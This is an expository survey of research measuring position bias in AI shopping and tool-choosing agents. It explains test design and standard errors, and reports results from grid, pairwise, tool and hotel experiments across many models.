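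Buecheler and colleagues run 1,152 trials for each sales claim, but on only six product pairs. They point out that the trials are not independent observations of products. The agent may be very sensitive to order with one pair of headphones and hardly at all with another, and asking about the same six pairs again won't reveal what happens with a seventh. If the test covers G pairs with m trials on each, the standard error of the average order gap is roughly:

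√[(τ² + v/m) / G]

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true order gap across pairs, and v/m is the sampling variance within a pair. Repeating the same pairs shrinks only v/m. Suppose τ is 20 points and a typical pair behaves like A and B, so v is about 0.8.

| Product pairs | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 | 8.6 points |
| 6 | 10,000 | 8.2 points |
| 60 | 1,000 | 3.8 points |

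Running ten times as many trials on the same six pairs barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original thousand trials over 60 pairs cuts it by more than half. Treating the original thousand trials as independent would give a standard error of 2.8 points, about a third of the correct figure.

Żatuchin's reanalysis of whether models favour text they wrote themselves shows how treating trials as independent can mislead. An analysis of individual trials made the preference look highly significant, at almost four standard errors from zero. But results varied between combinations of writer and judge about four times as much as the randomness of single trials could explain. A test that used the combinations as its units found no clear evidence of a preference (p = 0.14).

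A common way to account for the grouping is a clustered bootstrap. The tester randomly draws six pairs from the original six, allowing repeats, keeps all the trials for each pair drawn, and recalculates the result. Buecheler and colleagues do this 2,000 times and use the range covering the middle 95% of the results. They warn that with six pairs this range can still be too narrow, so they also report each pair separately and recalculate some results with one pair left out at a time.

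The number of trials is best set in advance. In the hotel audit, simulations showed that 3,024 choice sets per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a first-slot advantage of 2.87 points. A test too small to detect an effect that would matter to sellers can't support a claim that the agent has no position bias.

### Common faults

If every trial lists the products in the same order, the effect of position can't be separated from the effect of the product itself, and the problem is worse when the order reflects quality or popularity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* had agents and people choose songs, and in one condition the most popular songs came first. According to the paper, position bias could explain some of the concentration on popular songs in that condition. In the other conditions, each participant got the titles in a separately shuffled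 order, so a preference for early positions fell on different songs.

Labels cause a similar problem if the first listing is always "A" or "1". *Seeing Like a Shopper* separated the effect of the letter from that of position by assigning letters both in reading order and in reverse, and found nearly the same position effect either way. A shopping test can assign numbers at random or leave them out.

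Each model needs its own result, because averaging over models can hide a bias. If one model picks the first of two products 90% of the time and another picks it 10% of the time, the average is 50%. This could easily happen in practice, since *Advertising to Agents* found that OpenAI's models favoured the first of two listings and Claude the second. An average can also make a strong bias in one model look like a mild bias in all of them. In the hotel audit, for example, one model's first-slot advantage was about ten times the typical figure.

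A choice set with one obvious winner will usually show no order gap, but order may still have had an influence. In *Tampered ML*, even when models chose correctly in both orders, the order often changed their stated confidence and how long they reasoned. Sets with a correct answer can show whether position causes mistakes, though the answer can be less obvious to an agent than to the tester. In Allouah and colleagues' trials, GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest of eight otherwise identical products 9% of the time when the discount was 1%. A range of sets, from exact ties to clear winners, is better for measuring the size of a position effect. The tester can create one by starting with two identical products and raising the price of one in small steps, and then report the order gap at each step.

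## Measuring the effect on a product grid

The agent that bought a stapler from a screenshot was shopping in ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator), a mock online shop that Allouah and colleagues first described in August 2025. The researchers control everything on its pages, so they can move a product to another slot. They also published the code and data, so others can rerun the experiment on another model.

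The researchers filled the shop's two rows of four with real products from Amazon. They took eight listings from each of eight categories: staplers, toothpaste, toilet paper, mousepads, office lamps, iPhone covers, fitness watches and washing machines.

The main experiment used three models from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude and Gemini can do extra reasoning before they answer, but the researchers turned this off because GPT-4.1 has no such mode and because they thought reasoning models were too slow for an agent with a customer waiting. They did prompt every agent to explain its pick before making it.

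### Five hundred pages per category

For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the results page. Each version put the eight products in a new random order and also changed the listings themselves:

- They multiplied every price by a random factor, which for about two-thirds of listings fell between 0.74 and 1.35.
- They moved every rating up or down by as much as 80% of its distance from five stars, so a 4.5-star product could show anything from 4.1 to 4.9.
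- They multiplied every review count by a random factor, usually between about 0.4 and 2.7.
- They marked one to four listings "Sponsored", gave one of the others an "Overall Pick" tag, and told the agent that another had only one to five items left.

Changing the prices and ratings makes the products more evenly matched on some pages, so position can affect which one the agent picks. Because position, price and rating vary independently, the researchers can also compare the effect of a better slot with that of a lower price or a higher rating.

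With 500 pages in each of eight categories, each model had 4,000 choices to make. The final estimates use 3,756 of them for Claude Sonnet 4, 3,931 for GPT-4.1 and 3,953 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude has the most missing choices, at 6%, but that is too few to account for the effects below.

The researchers then fitted a conditional logit to the picks, pooling all eight categories. They estimated one effect for the top row, compared with the bottom row, and one for each of the first three columns, compared with the fourth. The results follow, with standard errors in brackets.

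| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.224 (0.046) | 1.045 (0.046) | 0.344 (0.041) |
| Column 1 | −0.297 (0.065) | 1.122 (0.061) | −0.264 (0.057) |
| Column 2 | 0.557 (0.058) | 0.019 (0.065) | −0.742 (0.061) |
| Column 3 | 0.416 (0.059) | −0.013 (0.066) | 0.162 (0.054) |

All three models favour the top row, and the effect is at least eight times its standard error for each. Their column preferences differ, and Columbia Business School summarises them as left for GPT-4.1, centre for Claude Sonnet 4 and right for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

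### From coefficients to picks

Coefficients are hard to picture, so it helps to convert them into picks. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 faces eight products that it finds equally appealing, so that only their slots can separate them. The second slot in the top row gets the top-row bonus and the column 2 bonus:

score = 1.224 + 0.557 = 1.781

The bottom right slot is in the comparison row and the comparison column, so its score is 0. The logit raises e to the power of each score, which gives the slot a weight:

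weight of top row, column 2 = exp(1.781) ≈ 5.94

weight of bottom row, column 4 = exp(0) = 1

The same calculation for the rest of the page gives 2.53, 5.16 and 3.40 for the other slots in the top row, and 0.74, 1.75 and 1.52 for the other slots in the bottom row. All eight weights add up to about 22. A slot's probability is its weight divided by this total:

top row, column 2 = 5.94 / 22 ≈ 27%

bottom row, column 4 = 1 / 22 ≈ 4.5%

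Without a position effect, Claude would pick each slot 12.5% of the time. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the second slot in the top row makes Claude about six times as likely to pick it. Moving it instead to the top left corner, where an English reader would start, makes Claude only about two and a half times as likely to pick it.

Here are the results for all three models.

| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
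|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

The top row gets 77% of Claude's picks, 74% of GPT-4.1's and 59% of Gemini's. But a seller can still get a bad slot within that row. The second slot from the left is the best on the page for Claude and the second worst for Gemini. The top left slot is the best only for GPT-4.1, which picks it much more often than any other slot and picks the bottom left about as often as each of the other top-row slots.

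On a grid, comparing only the first and last slots can badly understate the effect of position. In reading order, Gemini's first slot gets 13.1% of picks and its last gets 12.1%, an order gap of one point, but its slots range from 5.8% to 20.1%.

These percentages depend on the assumption that each slot's effect is the sum of a row effect and a column effect, which lets the logit describe eight slots with four coefficients. If GPT-4.1 picks the top left slot more often than that sum predicts, the logit can't represent the excess and will spread some of it over the other slots in that row and column. Giving each slot its own coefficient would avoid this but make the estimates less precise.

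### What the top row is worth

The same coefficients give a price-equivalent for the top row and for other advantages that a listing can gain.

| Improvement | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving from the bottom row to the top | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Gaining the Overall Pick tag | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Gaining 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Doubling the number of reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

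For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, being in the top row offsets roughly a doubling of the price, which is a larger effect than the shop's own endorsement has. For Gemini, the top row has no more effect than doubling the number of reviews. The 17% figure understates Gemini's sensitivity to position, though, because columns affect its choices more than rows do. By the same calculation, moving a listing from the second column to the third offsets a price rise of about 51%.

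The way the researchers varied prices would have doubled the price or more for only about one listing in a hundred, so the largest figures depend heavily on the logit's assumed relationship between price and choice. They don't show that a seller in the top row can charge double for the same stapler.

Another experiment in the same shop gives a stronger reason for caution. The researchers showed the agents eight listings that were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the cheaper one 99.5% of the time. The coefficients predict only about 13%, because a 1% discount adds almost nothing to a listing's score.

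The coefficients come from pages where the products differ in brand, price, rating and reviews all at once, and it is often unclear which is the best buy. The agent behaves quite differently when it can see that one listing is the same product at a lower price. The price-equivalents are therefore best read as measuring how much position matters when the best choice is unclear. Similarly, the percentages in the grid describe eight different products with equal overall appeal, and the effect might be stronger or weaker with eight identical listings.

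A seller who pays for a place in the top row will usually get a "Sponsored" tag with it, and all three models are less likely to pick a product with that tag. If a product in the bottom row has a 10% chance of being picked, the combined effect of moving it to the top row and adding the tag would be to raise that chance to about 25% with Claude and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only to 11% with Gemini, where the tag cancels most of the gain from the higher position.

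### The same products as text

With screenshots, the effect could come from the way models process images. They might read the top of a picture more accurately, or get less detail from the corners. To check this, Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a JSON list of the same eight products, without pictures. They varied the order, prices, ratings, reviews and tags as before.

The position effect survived. Converting the new coefficients into probabilities for equally appealing products gives these results for two of the models.

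| Place in the list | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30.2% | 27.4% |
| 2nd | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| 3rd | 15.7% | 12.7% |
| 4th | 11.3% | 8.1% |
| 5th | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| 6th | 8.0% | 11.2% |
| 7th | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| 8th | 4.1% | 9.3% |

Claude shows a clear primacy effect, with its picks falling steadily from the top of the list to the bottom. GPT-4.1 strongly favors the first place but shows no consistent pattern after that. Gemini 2.5 Flash favors the third place, where a product's odds of being picked are about twice those in the last. The Gemini result is less certain because the model was slow, so the researchers ran only 100 lists per category instead of 500.

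This rules out misread screenshots as the only cause of position effects. It also suggests that shops can't remove these effects by sending agents a data feed instead of a web page. But the pattern depends on the format. Claude picks products in the middle columns more often in the grid and products near the top more often in the list, so the position it picks most in the grid doesn't predict the one it picks most in the list.

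The replication does not show whether the models are responding to a product's position or to its number. A poster by Allouah and colleagues shows that each product in the list has a "product_number" field, which runs from 1 to 8, and that the agent is prompted to reply with the number of the product it picks. The first product is always number 1, so some of Claude's 30% could come from a preference for that number. The grid does not have this problem because its listings are not numbered.

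Position also matters less relative to price in the text version. For Claude, moving a product from last to first in the list offsets a price rise of about 118%, while moving it from the bottom right of the grid to the slot Claude favours most offsets a rise of about 200%. For GPT-4.1, the figures are 58% in the list and 284% in the grid. The models responded more strongly to price and ratings presented as plain data. For Claude, the effect of a higher rating roughly doubled.

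### When the model changes

Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release while the researchers were writing up their results, so they ran the new version on the same products, shuffling only the positions. The coefficient for the top row rose from −0.071 to 0.586, which means the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

The update turned a model with almost no preference between the rows into one with a clear preference for the top. If all eight products are equally appealing, the preview version's coefficient of −0.071 means it picks from the bottom row 52% of the time, while the official release picks from the top row 64% of the time. The column preferences changed less, and both versions avoided the two columns on the left.

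The update also moved sales between products. The shares of a Fitbit Versa watch and a Kenmore washing machine each fell by about 25 points, and the most popular office lamp and toilet paper both lost their lead to a rival. Nothing about the products had changed. A seller whose sales drop could easily mistake a change in how the model chooses products for the effect of a worse position, or the reverse, so position tests need to track both.

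A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. Allouah and colleagues repeated the main experiment in late September 2025, about seven weeks after the first run. The top-row coefficients for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had hardly changed, at 1.250 and 1.076. Gemini 2.5 Flash's had risen from 0.344 to 0.659, far more than chance would explain. For Gemini, a top-row position now offset a 40% price increase, up from 17% in August. The study's headline comparison uses the August figure, which no longer held in September.

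The researchers have since extended the work to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They report in a poster that position effects differ across models, so a shop still can't assume that one ranking works for every agent. This doesn't show whether the effects have grown or shrunk.

Product shares give indirect evidence of the position effect. *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, a marketing guide from Agile Brand Guide that summarises the study, reports that GPT-4.1 chose one brand of iPhone case 63% of the time, while its successor chose a different brand 95% of the time. The Fitbit Inspire watch's share of picks rose from about 45% with Claude Sonnet 4 to about 77% with Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 25% with GPT-4.1 to 6% with GPT-5.1.

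The original study measured these shares on shuffled pages. If the later one did too, the 95% figure means position could have had little effect in that category. A product that appears equally often in all eight slots and wins 95% of the time would still win about 60% of the time in its worst slot, even if all its losses came from there. When a model prefers certain products more strongly, fewer choices are close enough for position to decide, so position can affect sales less even if the model's lean toward certain positions stays the same. But this is a second-hand report of a few products, and position could have had a good deal more effect where the share was 77%.

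*Seeing Like a Shopper* reports position effects in its shelf test of the more recent Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, so the effects seem to have persisted beyond both earlier generations.

### What one screen leaves out

ACES tests a single decision on a page of eight products. They all fit on one screen, so the agent never has to scroll, and the results don't directly show what happens in a list of 20 or 50. The whole experiment uses only 64 products, and the small standard errors don't account for how much the effect would vary with different ones. Pooling the categories hides any differences between, say, toothpaste and washing machines.

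The imaginary buyer also asked only for a good product, with no particular requirements, which left more room for position to influence the choice. In a separate test, the researchers shuffled the positions again but specified a colour, brand or budget that only one of the eight products fitted. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 made none on budget or brand but failed to pick the right colour about 4% of the time. Page order therefore matters little when only one product fits the request. Many real requests probably fall in between, with a budget and a preference or two that still leave several candidates.

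ACES puts everything the agent needs on the results page, so it can't show whether position affects which products an agent investigates. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, studied this step with five models in 7,000 shopping sessions. The agents were less likely to inspect listings further down the ranking, and least likely to inspect those in the middle. In a shop with product pages, a bad position could therefore make an agent less likely to open a product's page and also less likely to pick the product when it chooses.

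Wadi and Ma also varied how much reasoning the models did, and found that position affected the final choice mostly at the lower levels of reasoning. ACES ran its models without extra reasoning, so its estimates may be higher than they would be for the same models with more reasoning. They would still be relevant to any agent whose developer has chosen speed over reasoning.

ACES had no human shoppers either. Its agents' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to published estimates for people choosing between brands, but there is no such comparison for position. The experiment therefore can't establish whether Claude's sixfold difference between slots is larger or smaller than a person would show on the same page. Wadi and Ma's comparison with human field data is more informative, at least about the search stage. Their agents inspected more listings than people did, and a low rank had less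 effect on whether they inspected a listing.

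## Measuring the effect between two options

Pairs are the simplest way to study why position effects vary so much in size, because a pair has only two orders. In the experiments below, the order gap ranges from zero to about 100 points, and a model that favours the first option in one experiment can favour the second in another.

### One page after the other

Cherep and colleagues put two products on separate pages of a mock shop, each open in its own browser tab. The agent starts on one page and receives only the text visible on the screen. It can click, scroll and switch tabs, and before each action it writes its thinking and a note to itself. The agent is instructed to visit every tab, to record what it needs as if it will never see the page again, and to add the best product to the cart. A trial ends when the agent adds something to the cart, or after ten actions.

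The researchers ran 17 models on three versions of this test, each with 50 pairs of products. In the first version, the products in each pair came from the same category, with prices up to 50% apart and ratings up to ten points apart on a scale of 100. For the second version, they picked pairs with equal ratings, and for the third they kept those pairs and made the prices equal too. One product often carried a sales message, such as a best-seller claim, but these messages appeared on the first page as often as on the second.

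The table gives the order gap for seven of the models, in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured the page it viewed first.

| Model | Original pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 92.0 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| o3 | 13.4 | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | −0.3 | −18.6 | −43.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |
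| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | −53.6 | −42.7 |

On the original pairs, GPT-4.1 Nano bought from the first page in roughly 94% of trials, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in about 32%. These were the only two models that didn't clearly prefer the higher-rated product.

Only four of the 17 models had a statistically clear gap on the original pairs. Thirteen did when the ratings were equal, and the same 13 did when the prices were equal too. All of these except GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the page they viewed second. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest example of position having more effect when the products are more evenly matched. Its gap was 2 points on the original pairs, 10.5 with equal ratings and 47.4 with equal ratings and prices.

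Thirty people also chose between the original pairs. Their order gap was 4 points, which chance could explain. They never saw the matched pairs, so people's choices might also depend more on order when the products are nearly tied.

### Why the second page might have an advantage

An agent that sees both products at once can compare them line by line. In the tab experiment, the agent can see the second product's page when it decides, but has only its own notes about the first. If it left a strength of the first product out of its notes, it can't consider that strength when it chooses.

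If the agent views both pages before choosing, buying the second product also takes fewer actions. Starting from the first page, it needs two actions to buy the second product, switching tabs and adding it to the cart. Buying the first product takes three, because the agent has to switch back. The instructions tell the agent to avoid unnecessary actions and warn that repeating an action lowers its chance of success. When two products look equally good, an agent that follows this advice has a reason to buy the one on the current page. It would not have this reason if both products appeared as cards in a single prompt.

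GPT-4.1 Nano could also prefer the first page simply because it buys from that page without opening the other. Cherep and colleagues report that some models committed to a product after very little exploration. They suggest that fast agents may be more sensitive to order, but leave that for future work.

Tab order is another possible cause. The page viewed first was always in the right-hand tab, which the agent's instructions call "Tab 1", and the page viewed second was in "Tab 0", which comes first in the list of open tabs. A model that seems to prefer the page it saw last may instead prefer the tab listed first.

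### How much could be chance?

The researchers randomised which product came first in each matched pair, but they seem to have run each pair in only one order. The 50 pairs, ten sales messages and three conditions (no message, message on the first product, message on the second) already account for all 1,500 set-ups in each version. This matters because a model could ignore position, have a firm favourite in every pair, and still show an order gap if its favourites happened to come first more or less than half the time. For 50 pairs, the standard deviation of this false gap would be:

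2 × √(0.25 / 50) ≈ 14 percentage points

A gap of 6 or 10 points is weak evidence, even where it is statistically significant in the regression. When the researchers switched from the original pairs to the pairs with equal ratings, 16 of the 17 models shifted towards the second page, by 7 to 29 points. GPT-4.1 went from favouring the first page by 7.7 points to favouring the second by 6.2, so near-ties don't simply strengthen each model's existing preference. Perhaps the more appealing products in the new set happened to be on the second page slightly more often.

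But chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 40 or 50 points. The two matched versions also make a cleaner comparison, because they use the same pairs. Making the prices equal widened the gap for nine of the 12 models that favoured the second page.

A smaller test gave six of the models 20 sets of three products. All six were less likely to choose the first product in the list, by 16 to 37 points. GPT-5 had favoured the first of two pages by 17 points, but it was 31 points less likely to choose the first of three. With so few sets, chance could affect these results even more than those for the pairs.

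### Both cards at once

Buecheler and colleagues put both product cards in one prompt, which avoids the problems of switching tabs and taking notes. They show every pair in both orders.

The study's main model was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It chose the first card in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, an order gap of about 13 points. That figure averages over many kinds of trial. One card usually carried an extra sentence, such as a claim about sales, and in most trials the product with that sentence also cost more, by up to 26%, so GPT-4o could often choose based on something other than position. Where the extra sentence had little influence, the first card's share rose to about 65%, a gap of 30 points. When the two products were identical and cost the same, GPT-4o chose the first one almost every time.

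With the same style of prompt, one model can have an order gap of 13, 30 or nearly 100 points, depending on how much other information in the listings it can use to choose. The other six models in the main results also almost always chose the first of two identical products. Llama 3.1 8B still chose the first in about 97% of trials when the cards differed in price and sales claims.

Unlike the other models, Jev, from TypeSafe AI, gives each option a probability instead of writing an answer. It still chose the first card in 60.1% of trials, and in every equal-price trial with no extra sentence, so the effect evidently doesn't depend on a model generating text. As in the tab experiment, each label always had the same position. The first card was always labelled "Left", so these results can't separate the effect of the position from the effect of the word.

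### What the first slot is worth

Even when the first of two identical products gets nearly 100% of the picks, its advantage can be small. In Buecheler and colleagues' test, raising its price by about 3% or less cut its share to half with four of the seven models. The last column of the table shows how often each model chose the more expensive product when it cost 10% more, averaged over both orders.

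| Model | Price-equivalent of the first slot | 95% interval | Picks of the more expensive product at +10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 1.0% to 1.1% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 1.0% to 1.5% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% | 1.2% to 11.0% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 1.4% to 6.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 8.8% to 21.0% | 35% |
| Nova Micro | at least 80% | not available | 44% |
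| Llama 3.1 8B | at least 80% | not available | 50% |

For a $130 pair of headphones, the first slot would offset a price difference of about $1.30 with GPT-4o, $4 with Llama 3.3 70B and $18 with GPT-4o mini.

A slot can win almost every equal-price trial and still be worth only 3% because a share of picks can't go above 100%. Once a slot gets nearly all the picks, its share can't show whether the model would give it up for a dollar or for fifty. Take two invented agents that both give the first slot a bonus of 5 in the logit described earlier. At equal prices, each picks the first of two identical products 99.3% of the time. Suppose the price coefficient γ is −160 for one agent and −10 for the other. The price-equivalents are:

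price-sensitive agent: exp(5 / 160) − 1 ≈ 3%

price-insensitive agent: exp(5 / 10) − 1 ≈ 65%

A tester who looked only at equal prices would see no difference between them.

The models at the top of the table choose by price when the prices differ and by position when they don't. For Llama 3.3 70B, the effect of position fades a little more gradually as the price difference grows. It chose the more expensive product in 30% of trials at a 2% difference, 18% at 5% and none at 10%. If it made all of those choices when the more expensive product was listed first, it chose the first product in about 60% of the trials with that order at a 2% difference.

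GPT-4o almost always chose the cheaper product when the prices differed by 2%, the smallest difference in the published results. Its estimated switching point of 1.0% comes from drawing a straight line between the results at zero and 2%, so the real one might be a few cents.

The figures of 80% or more at the bottom of the table reflect how the models respond to price more than how strongly they prefer a position. Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products in 37% to 50% of trials at every price difference from 2% to 80%, and a model that doesn't react to price will keep choosing its preferred slot whatever the product there costs. GPT-4o mini falls in between. A rival that is 14% cheaper can take half the picks from the first slot, but the model chose the more expensive product in 21% of trials even when the price difference was 80%.

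### When something besides price differs

These price-equivalents apply only to identical products. Buecheler and colleagues also measured, for each slot, how much more a product could cost if its card had an extra sentence. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and headphones.

| Sentence on the card | Extra price it offset when first | Extra price it offset when second |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by audio experts | 25.7% | 13.1% |
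| Best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 16.2% | 10.1% |
| Each unit has a printed serial number | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Only a few left in stock | 6.1% | 0.9% |

If the first slot were always worth 1%, moving a product from second to first should raise the extra price by about 2 points, because the move also takes that slot from its rival. The extra price rose by 5 to 6 points for three of the sentences and by almost 13 points for the expert recommendation.

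GPT-4o seems to react less to price when the cards also differ in some other way. The researchers estimated that its response to each extra 1% in price was about a quarter as strong with the best-seller claim as with no claim. When a model responds less to price, it takes a larger price difference to offset the same position advantage. This probably helps to explain why being first offset a 1% higher price for GPT-4o here, while being in the top row of Allouah and colleagues' grid, where the products differed in almost every way, offset roughly a doubling of the price for two other models.

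The researchers also made a version with pictures, in which a vision model saw both cards in one screenshot. At equal prices, the model chose the first card in every trial. That share fell as the price difference grew, but was still 78% at a difference of 30%. The 78% averages trials in which the first product was more expensive and trials in which it was cheaper. The model must therefore have chosen the first product at least 56% of the time when it cost 30% more, even if it always chose that product when it was cheaper.

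The first slot was therefore worth a price difference of more than 30% in this version, much more than it was worth to the five models at the top of the price table in the text version. The pictures could explain part of the increase, because price was no longer the only difference between the products. One had a plain photo and the other a more attractive scene. Buecheler and colleagues had also wanted to measure the effect of the better photo, but the preference for the first card was too strong for them to do so.

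### Choosing between two tools

The experiments in *Advertising to Agents* closely resemble shopping, except that the tools have no prices. An agent receives a request, such as one for a weather forecast for a particular city, along with descriptions of two software tools that might handle it, and must call exactly one. In the main experiments, each pair appeared in both orders, with the models' randomness at its lowest setting.

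GPT-5.4 nano, the small OpenAI model discussed earlier, had a 72-point order gap with identical listings, and so did GPT-5.4 mini. Most of the evidence comes from one set of tasks. On a second set, which the researcher held back until the analysis was finalized, the gap was 65 points for nano but only 35 for mini. In an earlier exploratory experiment with neutral descriptions, GPT-4o always took the first tool, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second by 59 points.

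The gap fell to zero for both nano and mini when a hard limit ruled one tool out. If the user wanted a forecast for Nairobi and one tool covered only the United States, neither model ever chose that tool.

A limit stated as a number worked less well. In some trials the user needed to email 120 people, and one tool could handle 500 recipients and the other only three, but the weaker tool's description also praised it. Across all tasks of this kind, nano picked the capable tool about half the time, with a rate of about 85% when that tool came second and about 13% when it came first. Nano had favoured the first slot by 72 points when the listings were identical, but here it favoured the second by 71. The split by position came from an analysis after the fact, and the paper doesn't explain the reversal, but it suggests that the direction of even a single model's position bias can depend on what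 the listings contain.

The same experiments also compare the effects of position and advertising. When both descriptions were plain, nano chose the first tool 76% of the time. When the second tool's description contained four kinds of praise, nano chose it 98% of the time, so praise outweighed position. For mini the two advantages were about equal, because it chose the first tool in 86% of the plain trials and the praised second tool in 82% of the trials with praise.

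Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, found still larger order effects, though not with products for sale. They reversed a customer's list of existing orders or flight reservations and recorded which one a customer-service agent looked up first. Across three models, reversing the list changed how often the agent started with a given record by 63 to 98 points. The agent could read the records in any order, so it had almost no reason to prefer one. When the researchers gave it a plan that named the record to read first, it followed the plan nearly every time, whether or not the list was reversed. That fits with what happened when a coverage limit decided between two tools. But the agent was looking up records, not buying anything, so the result can't be used to estimate a shopping agent's order gap.

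### What decides the size

In these experiments, the effect of order depends most on how close the products are to a tie. What counts as a tie depends partly on how strongly the model responds to price. In Cherep and colleagues' pairs with equal ratings but different prices, the six models that responded most to price had order gaps of 10.5 points or less. The four that responded least had gaps of 19 points (GPT-4.1 Mini), 38 (Claude Sonnet 4), 54 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 92 (GPT-4.1 Nano). This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a model that nearly always buys from the first page can't also choose by price.

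When two products differ in price, a model's preference for the cheaper one can hide its sensitivity to order. With equal ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both preferred the cheaper product by about 75 points. When the prices were also equal, Gemini's order gap rose from 10.5 points to 47, while GPT-5's rose only from 2 to 5.

Models from the same family can differ widely. On the pairs with equal ratings and prices, GPT-4.1 Nano had a gap of 93 points towards the first page, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini had gaps of 14 and 35 points towards the second. Reasoning models also differed. The gap was small for o3 and GPT-5, but DeepSeek R1, o4 Mini and GPT-5 Mini had clear gaps of 16 to 27 points.

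A model's preference for the first or second option can change with the format, so a result from one format may not hold in another. GPT-4o favoured the first of two cards and the first of two tools, but the second of two pages by almost 40 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second of two neutral tool descriptions in about four trials out of five, but chose the first of two identical product cards almost every time.

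## Measuring the effect in longer lists

With more than two products, a position bias can spread over several slots, and it is more likely that one product will stand out on its merits. In tests on lists of 5 to 48 items, the position effect ranged from almost none to a fourfold change in a product's odds of being picked.

### Five hotels

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* tested 12 models: four open ones, GPT-4o mini, three Gemini models and four Claude models. Every model chose from the same 3,024 sets of five hotels, shown as short text cards. All the hotels were four-star and near the city centre, but the researchers randomised seven other features, including the rating (3.9, 4.3 or 4.7), the number of reviews (45, 420 or 2,100) and the price ($129, $189 or $249 a night). The request came from a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who cared about sustainability.

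The table shows the results for each slot, averaged over all 12 models. The shares in the last column follow from the differences because the five shares must add up to 100%.

| Slot | Difference from the first slot | 95% interval | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | – | – | 22.3% |
| 2nd | −2.1 points | −3.1 to −1.1 | 20.3% |
| 3rd | −2.4 points | −3.4 to −1.4 | 20.0% |
| 4th | −3.6 points | −4.6 to −2.6 | 18.8% |
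| 5th | −3.7 points | −4.7 to −2.7 | 18.7% |

On average, the later slots are 2.93 points behind the first. Raising a hotel's price from $129 to $249 cost it 30.03 points, or about 0.25 points per dollar, so the first slot is worth:

price-equivalent = 2.93 / 0.25 ≈ $11.70 a night

The 95% interval runs from $8.60 to $14.90. The calculation assumes that every dollar of the increase has the same effect on the models' choices, but a hotel lost 21.4 points over the first $60 and only 8.7 over the next $60. The slot is therefore worth about $8 to a cheap hotel and $20 to an expensive one.

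The value of the first slot also varied by traveller, from $18.80 for the business traveller to $9.50 for the couple and $7.20 for the family. This is partly because the models responded more to price when the family was asking, so a smaller price difference could offset the slot. The business traveller also asked only for convenience and reliability, and the cards had little information about either, which may have made position matter more.

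These effects are small compared with that of a 4.7 rating, which was worth $126 more than a 3.9. Still, being listed first helped a hotel more than having a recent review, which added 1.6 points.

### What the average hides

The audit describes most of its models as nearly neutral about position. The exception is Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had a first-slot advantage of about 26 percentage points. If that figure is its lead over the average later slot, Gemini picked the first hotel about 41% of the time and each of the others about 15% of the time on average.

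Each model supplied a twelfth of the choices, so the average advantage for the other 11 is:

(12 × 2.93 − 26) / 11 ≈ 0.8 percentage points

By this estimate, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced about three-quarters of the pooled effect. At the pooled price effect of 0.25 points per dollar, the first slot would be worth about $3 a night with the other 11 models and over $100 with Gemini. The Gemini figure is rough because Gemini may respond to price differently from the other models. The study's summary figure of $12 therefore doesn't describe a typical model, and a hotel would need to know which model its customers' assistants use to estimate what the first slot is worth.

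The audit could reliably detect only much larger effects in a single model, so an average of 0.8 points doesn't prove that all 11 models ignore position.

### Why the audit could not separate place from label

The researchers planned an extra test with 297 of the choice sets to measure the effects of a hotel's letter and its place in the list separately. They labelled the hotels A to E independently of their order, so the hotel listed first might be labelled D. They planned to calculate the two effects from the probability that each model gave to each letter, but none of the models returned usable probabilities.

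Counting how often the models chose each letter is a cruder alternative. With 297 picks, a single model's first-slot advantage would have a margin of error of about six points. That would be small enough to detect an effect as large as Gemini's 26 points, but not one of 3 points.

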